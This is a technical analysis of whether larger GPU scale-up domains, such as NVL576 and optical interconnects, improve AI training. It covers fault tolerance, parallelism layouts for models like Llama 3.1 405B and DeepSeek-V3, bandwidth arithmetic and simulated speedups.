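Pooling gradients across the copies is the main complication, because a group of 62 GPUs splits the model differently from a group of 64. The healthy groups rearrange their gradients to match the damaged group's split, pool them, and then change them back. Most of this happens while the GPUs are busy with other calculations. On two servers with eight A100 GPUs each, the process slowed training by less than 1%.

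The damaged group would still be slower than the others, which would have to wait for it. Arfeen and colleagues suggest either giving it fewer training examples or letting its GPUs draw up to 30% more power so that they run faster. The extra power requires racks with stronger power supplies and cooling.

They tested these options in a simulation of 32,000 GPUs in domains of 32:

| Method | Largest loss of throughput | Spare domains needed to train without pauses |
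|---|---|---|
| Drop the damaged copy | 12% | 90 |
| Continue with fewer GPUs | 3% | 16 |
| Continue with fewer GPUs and more power | Under 1% | None |

Ninety spare domains would contain 2,880 GPUs, or about 9% of the cluster, so the savings are substantial. The method should also suit larger domains, because losing one GPU in 576 removes a much smaller share of the group than losing one in 32. But the large-scale results are simulated, and although the method reduces losses during the wait for repairs, the job still has to restart when a GPU fails.

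### Replaceable lasers and spare channels

Technicians can easily replace the laser modules of a co-packaged switch, but each module serves several ports. Lambda's switches have 18 modules for 144 ports, so one failure could interrupt eight ports at once unless the switch has a backup light source.

Links that use many slow channels can also include spares. In *VCSEL-based CPO*, Kohli and Teissier estimate that a 3.2 Tb/s converter with 512 small lasers would have a failure rate of about 100 FIT in the worst case. Adding 10% spare lasers would cut this to about 10 FIT. For microLEDs, they expect 15% spares to reduce the rate from 160 FIT to below 10.

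At 10 FIT, a full-speed NVL576 would lose a converter only about once in two years, although dust and firmware could still cause interruptions. These estimates are calculated rather than measured in the field. Coherent, whose lasers Kohli and Teissier use as their example, has a commercial interest in the work and promotes it in *Wide-and-Slow VCSEL Co-Packaged Optics* (2026).

### How Google works around failures

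Google's optical circuit switches can build a torus from any healthy cubes, so when a machine or link in one cube fails, the software restarts the job on a different set of cubes. Zu and colleagues calculate that, for a job on 1,024 machines, this flexibility lowers the share of time each machine must work from 99.9% with fixed wiring to 99%.

"Resiliency at Scale" reports 99.98% system availability for TPU v4, with hardware outages affecting about 1% of training jobs. Availability is lower for jobs that need more than about 3,200 chips, because too few spare cubes remain, so the 99.98% figure does not mean that all 4,096 chips were working that often.

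Google's figures for Ironwood give a better idea of what a very large job can expect. In Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, the company sets these levels for a pod of 144 cubes:

| Share of the month | Healthy, connected cubes | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 130 | 8,320 |
| 99% | 125 | 8,000 |

A job that needs to run 99% of the time should therefore use no more than 87% of the pod. Google can run smaller jobs on the remaining chips. One failed chip or link makes a whole cube unavailable for the largest jobs, but customers can still use its working chips.

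The optical switches are a shared risk. A pod has 48 of them, and if one fails, every cube loses a connection in the same position. At the daily failure rate of 0.04% that Zu and colleagues report, a switch in the pod would fail about every 52 days. The chips can route data around the missing links through their neighbours. In tests on nine workloads, this rerouting slowed training steps by 0.5% to 8.6%, and by 2.6% for the one large language model.

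Using many small switches would spread the risk of failure more widely. Amir and colleagues calculate that their proposed network of cheap optical switches would have a fault-free layout available more than 99.9% of the time for 1,024 GPUs and 98.9% of the time for 32,768.

Google has also worked to shorten interruptions. Zu and colleagues planned to move a job's state directly to a standby cube, without first saving it to storage. Vasudev and Pichika write that Google's software can now replace failed machines without a full restart.

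### What an NVLink domain would need

Spare chips are easier to use in a switched domain than in a torus, because software does not have to preserve a particular shape. A larger domain also needs proportionally fewer of them. If 0.1% of GPUs are out of service, a 576-GPU domain with three spares has enough working GPUs 99.7% of the time. A 72-GPU rack needs one spare to do about as well. Spares would make up 0.5% of the larger domain and 1.4% of the rack.

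This calculation assumes that GPUs fail independently, but a power or cooling fault could disable a whole rack. Spares also work best when the network has full bandwidth between racks. With a quarter of that bandwidth, a spare in another rack would exchange data more slowly than the GPU it replaced.

Failed links should do less damage than failed GPUs in an NVL576, because the optical links run only between switches. At full bandwidth, each rack would have 648 optical links to the second layer of switches. Losing one would remove about 0.15% of the rack's bandwidth to other racks, provided that traffic spread evenly over the remaining links. If a first-layer switch chip failed, each GPU in the rack would lose 1/72 of its bandwidth.

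After a link failure, the fabric would have to reroute traffic quickly enough to keep the job running and spread it well enough that no remaining link became a bottleneck. Xu and colleagues warn that failing optical parts can cause lost packets and uneven loads, which are especially harmful in a scale-up fabric because its chips rely on predictable delays. They consider fast, lightweight rerouting an open problem. NVIDIA does not appear to have published tests of such rerouting on an optical NVLink domain.

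## How would a larger domain change the way a model is divided among chips?

A domain of 72 chips is large enough for the most demanding traffic in the published layouts of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Moving either model unchanged into a domain of 576 or 1,152 chips would mostly shift onto faster links traffic that a slower network handles fairly well. To gain more, designers would have to divide the model differently by spreading its experts over more chips and using fewer pipeline stages. Both changes have limits, and chips with more memory already allow shorter pipelines without a larger domain.

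### What the chips send one another

Training runs each batch of text forward through the layers to get predictions, then backward to calculate gradients. Engineers usually split the batch into micro-batches and run them one after another. The table lists what chips send during training under each kind of parallelism.

| Parallelism | What a chip sends | How often | Does computation wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
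| Tensor | Partial results for every token | Typically twice per layer in each direction | Yes, within every layer |
| Expert | Each token's data to its chosen experts, then the results back | Two transfers per expert layer in each direction | Yes, unless the chip has other tokens to work on |
| Pipeline | The output of the last layer in its stage | Once per micro-batch in each direction | The next stage waits, but may have other micro-batches to process |
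| Data | Gradients, and sometimes weights | Usually once per training step | Mainly at the end of the step |

The amounts of data sent also differ greatly. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on 16,384 H100s in which each copy of the model processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. At the reported speed of 400 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per GPU, a step takes about 6.2 seconds. The next table shows how much data each GPU sends per step, estimated from the model's dimensions. The estimates assume a simple pipeline and no overlap between communication and computation.

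| Traffic | Sent per GPU per step | Time at 450 GB/s (H100 NVLink) | Time at 100 GB/s (one 800 Gb/s port) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 240 GB | 0.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Pipeline | 9 GB | 0.02 s | 0.09 s |
| Data | 19 GB | 0.04 s | 0.19 s |

Tensor traffic would take nearly 40% of the step over a scale-out port, so it has to stay on the fast links. Pipeline and gradient traffic together would take less than 5%, which is the most a larger domain could save if the layout stayed the same. That share would be higher with newer GPUs, which finish the step sooner but send just as much data.

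Data parallelism can require more communication than this. To save memory, some training software splits the weights among the copies, and each chip fetches a layer's weights just before using them, again for every micro-batch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with exchanging gradients once per step, on eight B300 GPUs. Raising the batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million increased utilisation from 25% to 41% with one exchange per step, but only from 26% to 30% with repeated fetching. A designer who needs repeated fetching has more reason to keep those transfers inside the fast domain.

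### How much bandwidth do tensor and expert parallelism need?

A simple model gives the time that an exchange takes:

time = rounds × latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth

A round is a set of transfers that must finish before the next set can start. Latency here includes the time to launch and synchronise the transfers, as well as the delay on the wire.

Xu and colleagues apply this to tensor parallelism in Llama 3.1 405B. The model represents each token as 16,384 two-byte numbers, so 8,192 tokens take up 268 MB. Eight chips add up their partial results in a ring, and each must send 2 × 7/8 of that, or 470 MB. The ring takes 14 rounds, and a delay of one microsecond per round adds almost nothing to the total time. To finish in one to two milliseconds, each chip needs 235 to 470 GB/s of bandwidth.

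Xu and colleagues assumed this time limit for a model reading a long prompt, but it seems reasonable for training too. At the speed Meta reported, a layer's forward pass on one sequence takes about 16 milliseconds, and two such exchanges would account for two to four of those milliseconds.

Their expert-parallel example is the DeepSeek-V3 calculation behind the 117 to 235 GB/s quoted earlier. Each token is represented by 7,168 two-byte numbers, so sending 512 tokens to eight experts each takes 58.7 MB of traffic if all the experts are on other chips. About as much comes back, for a total of 117 MB. A group of 64 chips needs 7.5 to 15 TB/s in total.

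The table shows how long both exchanges would take at different link speeds, ignoring latency and overhead.

| Bandwidth each way | Example | Llama, 470 MB (limit 1–2 ms) | DeepSeek-V3, 117 MB (limit 0.5–1 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | InfiniBand in DeepSeek's cluster | 9.4 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 100 GB/s | 800 Gb/s scale-out port | 4.7 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 450 GB/s | NVL576 with a quarter of full bandwidth between racks | 1.0 ms | 0.26 ms |
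| 900 GB/s | NVL72 | 0.5 ms | 0.13 ms |

A scale-out port is much too slow for the tensor exchange but only slightly too slow for the expert exchange. That helps explain how DeepSeek could train V3 with expert groups spanning eight servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers sent tokens to the experts as one-byte numbers and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. With these changes, the 512 tokens in the example put about 44 MB on InfiniBand, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. The engineers then hid most of the remaining delay by running computation while the data moved.

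A faster chip needs more bandwidth to keep communication from slowing it down. DeepSeek's engineers calculate in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that each GB/s of bandwidth can hide the expert traffic for about 6.1 TFLOP/s of computation in their largest model. A B200 GPU peaks at about 4,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so it would need roughly 730 GB/s to hide all of this traffic at full speed. An NVL72 provides each GPU with 900 GB/s. The engineers write that adding bandwidth above the threshold for hiding all the traffic brings "diminishing returns", and they advise chip makers to aim for this balance.

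### How many chips hold one copy?

Each copy of Llama was split across 128 chips, in 16 pipeline stages of eight chips each. DeepSeek-V3 was also split into 16 stages, but the 256 experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips, four to a chip. Its layout therefore took 16 × 64 = 1,024 chips, half of the 2,048 in DeepSeek's cluster.

"One copy" is a loose description of DeepSeek-V3's layout. Each stage splits only its experts among its 64 chips, and every chip has its own copy of the stage's other layers. DeepSeek's pipeline also takes in data from both ends, which requires storing the parameters twice.

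The number of chips needed for one copy of a model depends on the type of chip as well as the model. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software, gives two newer layouts for DeepSeek-V3. Both keep the 64-chip expert groups, but the H100 layout has eight stages, so a copy takes 512 chips, while the GB200 layout has four stages and takes 256. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes a layout for Kimi K2, another large mixture-of-experts model, that has 16 stages of 16 chips, or 256 chips in total.

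The next table shows how much of each layout fits inside one domain.

| Layout (chips per stage × stages) | 8 chips | 72 chips | 576 chips | 1,152 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (8 × 16) | 1 stage | 9 stages | 4 copies | 9 copies |
| Kimi K2 (16 × 16) | Half a stage | 4 stages | 2 copies | 4 copies |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 (64 × 4) | An eighth of a stage | 1 stage | 2 copies | 4 copies |
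| DeepSeek-V3, original (64 × 16) | An eighth of a stage | 1 stage | 9 stages | 1 copy |

Tensor and expert traffic stays within a stage, so the domain must hold at least one whole stage. Eight chips are enough for Llama, and 72 are enough for all four layouts. NVIDIA's engineers found that on the GB200 they no longer had to hide DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic, and that the main bottleneck was now how fast the CPU could issue work to the GPU.

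A domain of 576 or 1,152 chips would also carry the pipeline traffic over its fast links, leaving only gradients to the scale-out network. If a domain held nine copies of Llama, the copies could first pool their gradients over the fast links. Each chip would then exchange only a ninth of its share with other domains, or about 2 GB per step instead of 19 GB. This would save little time, because exchanging the full 19 GB takes only 0.19 seconds.

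Software has to take into account where a domain ends to get any of these benefits. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers report that one of their training frameworks had no information about racks, so it could spread expert groups across several racks without warning. Keeping each group within one NVL72 rack raised throughput by 20%.

A single layer can occupy more than 72 chips when a model trains on long documents. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta split each sequence 16 ways, a method called context parallelism, on top of the eight-way tensor split, so 128 chips worked together on each stage. Those chips would fit in a domain of 576 but not in one of 72. The benefit for Llama might be small, however, because Meta found that exchanging data between parts of a sequence took little time compared with the computation.

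### Would a larger domain shorten the pipeline?

A pipeline wastes time while it fills and empties. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, each stage works for *m* time slots, but the last stage cannot start until the first micro-batch has passed through the other *p* − 1. A pass therefore takes *m* + *p* − 1 slots, and the idle share is

(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

| Stages | Idle share with 64 micro-batches | Idle share with 16 micro-batches |
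|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19% | 48% |
| 8 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6% |

Meta's case is closer to the right-hand column. It kept the batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences per step instead of 32. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Short pipelines are therefore most useful in very large clusters, where each copy of the model processes few micro-batches.

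Better scheduling can also reduce idle time. Meta interleaved its pipeline by giving each GPU several separate pieces of the model, which shortens each time slot. With eight one-layer pieces per GPU, 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the idle share would be about 10% instead of 48%. DeepSeek's two-ended schedule, DualPipe, cuts the idle time of a 16-stage pipeline by more than two thirds if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Either schedule would leave less idle time for a larger domain to remove.

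If a pipeline has a quarter as many stages, each stage has four times as many layers to store. A designer can make room by using more chips per stage. Llama's 128 chips could form four stages of 32, and DeepSeek-V3's 1,024 could form four stages of 256. A stage of 256 chips would not fit in an NVL72 but would fit in an NVL576, so a domain of several racks would make this layout practical.

The saving may be smaller than the table shows, because widening a stage can also reduce the number of micro-batches. In DeepSeek-V3's layout, each chip in a stage processes its own sequences. Widening the stage from 64 chips to 256 would divide the same batch among four times as many chips, leaving each with 16 micro-batches instead of 64. The idle share would fall only from 19% to 16%. Reaching 4.5% would take a larger batch or smaller micro-batches. Llama's layout avoids this problem because all the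 chips in a stage work on the same sequences.

More memory per chip is another way to store more layers in each stage, and so far the usual one. NVIDIA's engineers attribute the shorter DeepSeek-V3 pipeline on the GB200 to its 192 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 512 B200 GPUs in ordinary eight-GPU servers, with all expert traffic kept inside each server. The model's developers cut the pipeline from 16 stages to eight because the B200 has more memory than the H200 they used before. The software behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has no pipeline parallelism.

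### Spreading the experts more widely

Expert parallelism suits a large domain because the data each chip sends hardly grows with the size of the group. If tokens spread evenly across a group of *g* chips, (*g* − 1)/*g* of the chosen experts are on other chips. The table applies this to the DeepSeek-V3 example, with 512 tokens per chip.

| Chips in the group | Experts per chip | Tokens per expert | Data each chip sends |
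|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 128 | 103 MB |
| 64 | 4 | 1,024 | 116 MB |
| 256 | 1 | 4,096 | 117 MB |

In a larger group, each chip does a few big matrix multiplications instead of many small ones, which uses its arithmetic units better. A larger group also makes small micro-batches more practical. With 256 chips, each could process 128 tokens at a time and every expert would still receive 1,024 tokens, as many as in the 64-chip group. This could recover some of the pipeline saving. However, attention works on whole sequences, so the designer might also have to split sequences among chips.

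A domain of several racks would also remove the need for limits like DeepSeek's four-server rule, provided the links between racks were fast enough. The model could then send each token to whichever experts suited it best.

The number of experts in a layer limits how many chips they can be spread across. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 per layer, and so does the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026). Once each chip has a single expert, a designer can use more chips only by duplicating or splitting experts. Uneven demand is also a bigger problem at that point, because a chip with one popular expert has no less popular ones to balance its load, and the rest of the group has to wait for the busiest chip.

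*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* shows a different way to fill a large domain. Lightmatter's simulation splits each layer across a group of 16 chips and spreads the experts across 32 such groups, or 512 chips in total. The simulated optical domain has exactly 512 chips, so all 32 groups fit. The 144-chip electrical domain used for comparison holds only nine groups, so the expert traffic has to use the slower network. A layout like DeepSeek-V3's, with 64 chips per stage and no tensor parallelism, would have fitted in either domain.

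### Why tensor parallelism stops growing

Adding chips to a tensor-parallel group reduces the computation each chip does, but not the data it sends. In a ring of *n* chips, each sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the token data. That is 1.75 times with eight chips and nearly twice with 64. The number of rounds, 2(*n* − 1), also grows with the number of chips. The table shows the estimated time for one Llama layer to process 8,192 tokens forward and backward, including four exchanges. The estimates assume B200-class chips that compute at 900 TFLOP/s (40% of their 16-bit peak), 900 GB/s links and one microsecond per round.

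| Chips in the group | Computation | Communication | Share of time spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.9 ms | 2.1 ms | 9% |
| 32 | 5.5 ms | 2.6 ms | 32% |
| 64 | 2.7 ms | 2.9 ms | 51% |
| 576 | 0.3 ms | 7.0 ms | 96% |

Other algorithms need fewer rounds, and software can overlap some of the communication with computation. But even with no latency, a group of 576 chips would spend nearly eight times as long sending data as computing.

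The computation would also become less efficient than the table assumes. The largest matrices in Llama's layers are 53,248 columns wide. Splitting them among eight chips gives each chip 6,656 columns, but splitting them among 576 gives each only about 92. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks that are commonly 128 columns wide or more, so a chip with 92 columns could not fill one block.

For Llama, the choice between tensor groups of eight with 16 pipeline stages and groups of 32 with four stages depends on the number of micro-batches. With 64 micro-batches and a simple pipeline, the chips would spend about 74% of their time computing in groups of eight and 65% in groups of 32. With 16 micro-batches, groups of 32 would be better, at 57% compared with 47%. Interleaving the pipeline into eight pieces per GPU would make groups of eight better again.

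This may explain a result in *InfiniteHBD* (2025), which simulated a proposed optical domain. The best tensor-parallel group size for Llama 3.1 405B grew with the cluster, even though the simulation included the lower efficiency of smaller matrices. To allow such large groups, however, *InfiniteHBD* had to simplify the model's attention layers. The real layers have eight shared sets of keys and values (the stored data that attention looks up for each token), which divide evenly among eight chips but not among more.

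Mixture-of-experts models reach the limit sooner because their experts are small. Those in DeepSeek V4 Flash are 2,048 columns wide, so a 64-way split would leave each chip with 32 columns. NVIDIA's engineers recommend keeping each expert whole on one chip. They report that for Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer, spreading the experts over eight chips worked better than splitting each expert across two chips with four-way expert parallelism. *InfiniteHBD* favoured tensor parallelism in its simulation of a mixture-of-experts model, but it simulated expert groups of at most eight chips, not the wider groups that a larger domain would allow.

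## How much faster does training run in a larger domain?

A larger domain speeds up training considerably if the old one was too small to hold a whole expert group, and otherwise hardly at all. In simulations, the gain ranges from less than 1% to about a factor of two. The published layouts of current models mostly keep the heaviest traffic within 72 GPUs, so training these models in a 576-GPU domain would probably be only a few per cent faster. Outsiders cannot easily test this because the only 576-GPU NVLink domain so far is NVIDIA's Blackwell prototype.

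Training on a Blackwell NVL576 would have to run about 27% faster to offset the cost of its pluggable transceivers with full bandwidth between racks, or about 7% faster with a quarter of that bandwidth.

### Lightmatter's simulation

Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects, reports some of the largest gains. Its paper *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* simulates 32,768 GPUs training a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters. It compares a baseline of 144-GPU copper domains, where each GPU can send 14.4 Tb/s, with 512-GPU optical domains, where each can send 32 Tb/s. Both use the same scale-out network, at 1.6 Tb/s.

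Training ran 1.6 times as fast in the optical version when each layer had 32 experts and each token used one. It ran 2.7 times as fast with 256 smaller experts, eight of them active. Some of this came from the extra bandwidth. When the engineers gave the baseline 512-GPU domains too, the optical version was still 1.4 times as fast in the 32-expert case and 1.3 times in the 256-expert case. Dividing the speedups leaves the effect of domain size alone:

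- 32 experts: 1.6 ÷ 1.4 = 1.1
- 256 experts: 2.7 ÷ 1.3 = 2.1

Even the factor of 2.1 probably overstates the speedup over a well-tuned baseline. Lightmatter used the same layout in both systems, and it fits a 512-GPU domain exactly but not a 144-GPU one. An engineer limited to 144 GPUs per domain would have looked for a layout that fit that size.

### Where the gains flatten

*Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by searching thousands of layouts for each simulated system and keeping the fastest. Three of the four authors work at Intel, which sells AI chips, and they favour the flat optical network they test. Their tool's estimates came within 10% of real training speeds on 64 H100s, but those GPUs were in domains of eight, so the check did not cover large domains.

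The study compared ordinary clusters, where a GPU has 1,600 GB/s inside its domain and 200 GB/s outside it, with a flat network that provides 1,600 GB/s to every GPU, in effect making the whole cluster one domain. The table shows the gains on a cluster of about 8,000 GPUs for two models, each of which sends a token to two experts per layer.

| Model | Experts per layer | Domain grows from 64 to 128 GPUs | Flat network replaces 128-GPU domains |
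|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters | 16 | 25–39% faster | Less than 1% faster |
| 29 trillion parameters | 128 | Little change | About 30% faster |

The smaller model trains practically as fast in a domain of 128 GPUs as in one of 8,192. The larger model gains nothing from a 128-GPU domain because its expert group still does not fit.

Tithi and colleagues also varied the domain from 8 to 1,024 GPUs with a slower scale-out network. The curves bent at 64 GPUs for the smaller model, which has 16 experts, and at 512 for the larger, which has 128. Both numbers would match a layout that splits every expert across four chips. Once all the experts fitted inside the domain, the remaining scale-out traffic took less than 1% of the running time. The smaller model's threshold seems to lie between 64 and 128 GPUs, depending on the layout and the scale-out network.

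The 29-trillion-parameter model is hypothetical and about ten times the size of Kimi K3, the largest open model that Xu and colleagues list. Even for this model, a 30% gain would barely cover the cost of full-speed pluggable optics.

A Georgia Tech simulation shows the same threshold at a smaller scale. Yoon, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects*, modelled domains of 16 GPUs, each domain on one silicon wafer with optical links. They first joined each pair of wafers with a single 200 GB/s link, then gave every GPU its own 800 GB/s port to the other wafers. The change cut the training step from 1,955 to 865 milliseconds for Mixtral 8x7B, whose expert groups each covered two wafers, but left it at about 494 milliseconds for LLaMA-MoE, whose groups each fitted on one. The size of Mixtral's gain means little, because the original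 link was unrealistically slow for 16 GPUs to share.

More memory per GPU can replace a larger domain. Tithi and colleagues compared a flat network with 64-GPU domains on 512 GPUs. For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, the flat network's speed advantage shrank from 30% to 2% as they increased each GPU's memory above 80 GB, because the model needed less tensor parallelism and therefore less communication.

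A good layout is also easier to find on a flat network. Among the best 5,000 layouts for each system, the slowest was 5% behind the fastest on the flat network, but up to 80% behind on the two-level networks. A team without the time or skill to find the best layout could therefore gain much more from a flat network than the table shows.

*ChipLight* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger speedup. In simulation, its design of multi-chip packages with optical links reached 19.58 times the throughput of conventional GPUs. However, the design changed the packages, the network and the layout together, so the result does not isolate the effect of domain size. The paper's 41% gain over an earlier design is more useful, because that design also had multi-chip packages and optics and cost about the same. The gain came from allocating optical links according to the traffic each kind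 of parallelism creates. In ring exchanges, each chip sends data to only a few neighbours, so most links of an all-to-all network stay idle. Rewiring the optical links may therefore speed up training without a larger switched domain.

### Measurements on real machines

In the most relevant measurement, NVIDIA's engineers reported a 20% gain for Nemotron 3 Ultra when they kept each expert group inside one NVL72 rack. This supports the threshold seen in the simulations, but for a domain of 72 GPUs rather than 576.

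NVIDIA has also published a training speed for DeepSeek V4 Flash on GB200 GPUs. Its software guide, *DeepSeek-V4*, reports 190 TFLOP/s per GPU, only about 4% of the chip's 8-bit peak, from a 100-step run that checked whether the software worked. The guide gives no result for eight-GPU servers, so we can't tell from it how much the larger domain contributed.

Google reported 46% utilisation for PaLM on TPU v4 pods, compared with Meta's 41% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in domains of eight H100 GPUs. The difference is small, and the pods' larger domains may not explain it. The models differ, and a TPU v4 has little more than a quarter of an H100's peak speed, which makes high utilisation easier to reach.

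Communication can take a lot of time even inside a single domain. Yoon and colleagues trained a Mixtral-style model on eight H100s connected by NVLink and found that sending tokens to experts and back took 44% of each step on average. Faster links or better software might have reduced this, but a larger domain could not have, because all eight GPUs already shared one.

### How software hides slow links

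DeepSeek-V3 is the best evidence that careful software can make up for small domains. Each expert group spanned eight servers of eight GPUs, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the pipeline and expert traffic can run entirely during computation.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how DualPipe, DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, overlaps communication with computation. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another and splits each into smaller pieces of computation and communication. While one micro-batch's tokens are in transit, the GPU computes on the other's. However, part of each GPU has to move data and cannot compute.

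DeepSeek's training run processed 14.8 trillion tokens in about 57 days on 2,048 H800 GPUs, using 2.788 million GPU-hours. With 37 billion parameters active per token, each GPU averaged roughly 330 TFLOP/s, compared with 400 for Meta's Llama run. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the GPUs were still far from their peak, but the lack of a larger domain did not leave them idle.

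The time a faster link saves depends on how much communication overlaps with computation. A training step takes as long as the two added together if they don't overlap, and only as long as the slower one if they overlap perfectly. The table shows the speedup from moving traffic to a link nine times as fast, which is how NVL72's links compare with an 800 Gb/s scale-out port.

| Communication time on the slow link, as a multiple of computation time | Speedup without overlap | Speedup with perfect overlap |
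|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | None |
| 1 | 1.8 | None |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The copper and scale-out links in Lightmatter's simulation also differ by a factor of nine. If the simulation did not overlap communication with computation, a speedup of 2.1 would imply that communication on the slow links took about 1.4 times as long as computation. Perfect overlap would then reduce the speedup to 1.4.

Whether software can hide the traffic depends on how fast the chips compute. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a technical blog post, derives the threshold that DeepSeek's engineers give in *DeepSeek-V4*. Let *h* be the number of values that represent a token and *d* the width of an expert.

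- Running one token through one expert takes 6*hd* operations.
- Sending the token out at one byte per value and returning the result at two bytes takes 3*h* bytes.
- The chip therefore does 2*d* operations for every byte it sends or receives.

The length of the token cancels out, so only the width of the experts matters. Narrower experts do less work per byte, so they need faster links. The next table applies this to both V4 models at 900 TFLOP/s (40% of a B200's 16-bit peak) and 1,800 TFLOP/s (40% of its 8-bit peak).

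| Model | Expert width | Bandwidth needed at 900 TFLOP/s | At 1,800 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,072 | 146 GB/s | 293 GB/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2,048 | 220 GB/s | 439 GB/s |

A 100 GB/s scale-out port is too slow in every case, so the software that worked well for DeepSeek on H800s would leave some traffic exposed on newer GPUs. This is a good argument for replacing eight-GPU servers with NVL72 racks, which provide 900 GB/s. It is a weak argument for a 576-GPU domain unless expert groups outgrow 72 GPUs.

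DeepSeek also reduced the traffic by limiting each token to four servers. Dropping such limits in a larger domain, as Lightmatter suggests, might produce a better model for the same computation. Lightmatter's speedups do not include this benefit.

### Delays that a larger domain can add

A second layer of switches makes traffic harder to manage. In a single-tier fabric, a GPU sends data through one of its ports, and the switch at the other end has only one route to the destination. If a link fails, the GPU uses its other ports. With two tiers, the switches must also divide traffic among many routes to the upper layer. If they keep each stream on one route, several large streams may congest the same link. If they spread a stream's packets across routes, some arrive out of order, and operations that depend on order have to wait.

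Congestion can also spread. Scale-up switches have small buffers, and when a switch fills its buffer, it makes its neighbours stop sending, which may fill their buffers too. A collective exchange ends only when its slowest transfer does, so one overloaded link can delay every chip in the group.

Xu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that back competing fabrics, found that the standards differ in how far they address this:

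- SUE-T, a successor to Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet, leaves multi-tier congestion control and integrated failover to future work.
- UALink avoids the problem by excluding links between switches.
- Huawei's Unified Bus and ETH+, a standard that Alibaba helped to found, offer optional congestion control for larger networks.
- Tesla has used its own protocol, TTPoE, in two-tier networks.

For NVLink, they found too little public information to tell whether it has congestion control. Solutions to congestion exist, but buyers have little evidence of how well they work in a large domain under load. The speedups from Tithi and colleagues assume that real transfers reach 80% of the links' bandwidth, which congestion might prevent.

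Heat adds a delay in some optical designs. Yoon and colleagues studied converters directly beneath a GPU that use microring resonators, tiny silicon loops that each select one wavelength of light. A ring's wavelength shifts with temperature. The GPU warms up when it computes and cools down when it waits for data, so the temperature of the converter layer swings by 10 to 11°C within tens of milliseconds. A small heater corrects each ring, but in the simulation its control circuit, which has the speed of a published device, can only follow changes of up to 0.06°C per millisecond. The layer can cool six times as fast, and the link carries no data until the heater catches up.

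A transfer of a few milliseconds may then have to wait for tens of milliseconds. Yoon and colleagues first estimated that training steps would take 1.58 times as long for Mixtral and 2.82 times as long for LLaMA-MoE. But a stalled GPU does less work and produces less heat, which shortens the next stall. After they included this feedback and scaled the results to the full number of layers, the estimates fell to about 1.16 and 1.25 times as long.

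Engineers could remove the stall by making the control circuit eight times as fast, starting the heater when the GPU begins or ends a burst of work, or keeping the GPU near 75% of peak power with dummy calculations. Yoon and colleagues prefer a ring made of a different material, whose wavelength barely changes with temperature. Their thermal model came within 15% of the temperature swing they measured on an H100 with bursts of about 300 milliseconds, but no one has taken measurements on a GPU stacked on optics under a real workload.

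This problem should not affect GPUs in NVIDIA's planned NVL576, which use copper to reach the first switch. It matters more for Lightmatter's design, which puts heated microrings directly under the processor. Lightmatter's training simulation treats each transfer as a fixed delay plus a time per byte, so it leaves out such stalls.

### Is inference the main reason to build large domains?

Large domains probably have a stronger commercial case in inference (running a finished model for users) than in training. A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before it, so software has little other work to do during a delay.

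Xu and colleagues show how little time Llama 3.1 405B has for communication when generating tokens. They assume two tensor-parallel exchanges in each of the model's 126 layers, or 252 per token. To produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds with at most a tenth of that time spent on communication, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. One token is only 33 kilobytes, which a 900 GB/s link can send in 0.04 microseconds, so nearly all the exchange time is latency. In training, the same exchange may carry 8,192 tokens and last 500 microseconds, so a few microseconds of latency hardly matter.

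This favours scale-up links over a scale-out network, but not ever larger domains. A second tier of switches adds about 0.45 microseconds each way. Over the 14 rounds of an eight-chip ring, that adds up to 6.3 microseconds, more than the whole budget at the faster speed. An engineer would therefore keep such a group inside one rack.

A larger domain helps mainly by letting the experts be spread over more chips. During generation, a chip often spends more time reading weights from memory than calculating with them. Spreading out the experts leaves each chip with fewer weights to read and lets each expert process more users' tokens at once. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks inference on NVL72 racks, writes that this wide expert parallelism, along with running prompt processing and generation on separate GPUs, "can considerably improve performance per dollar".

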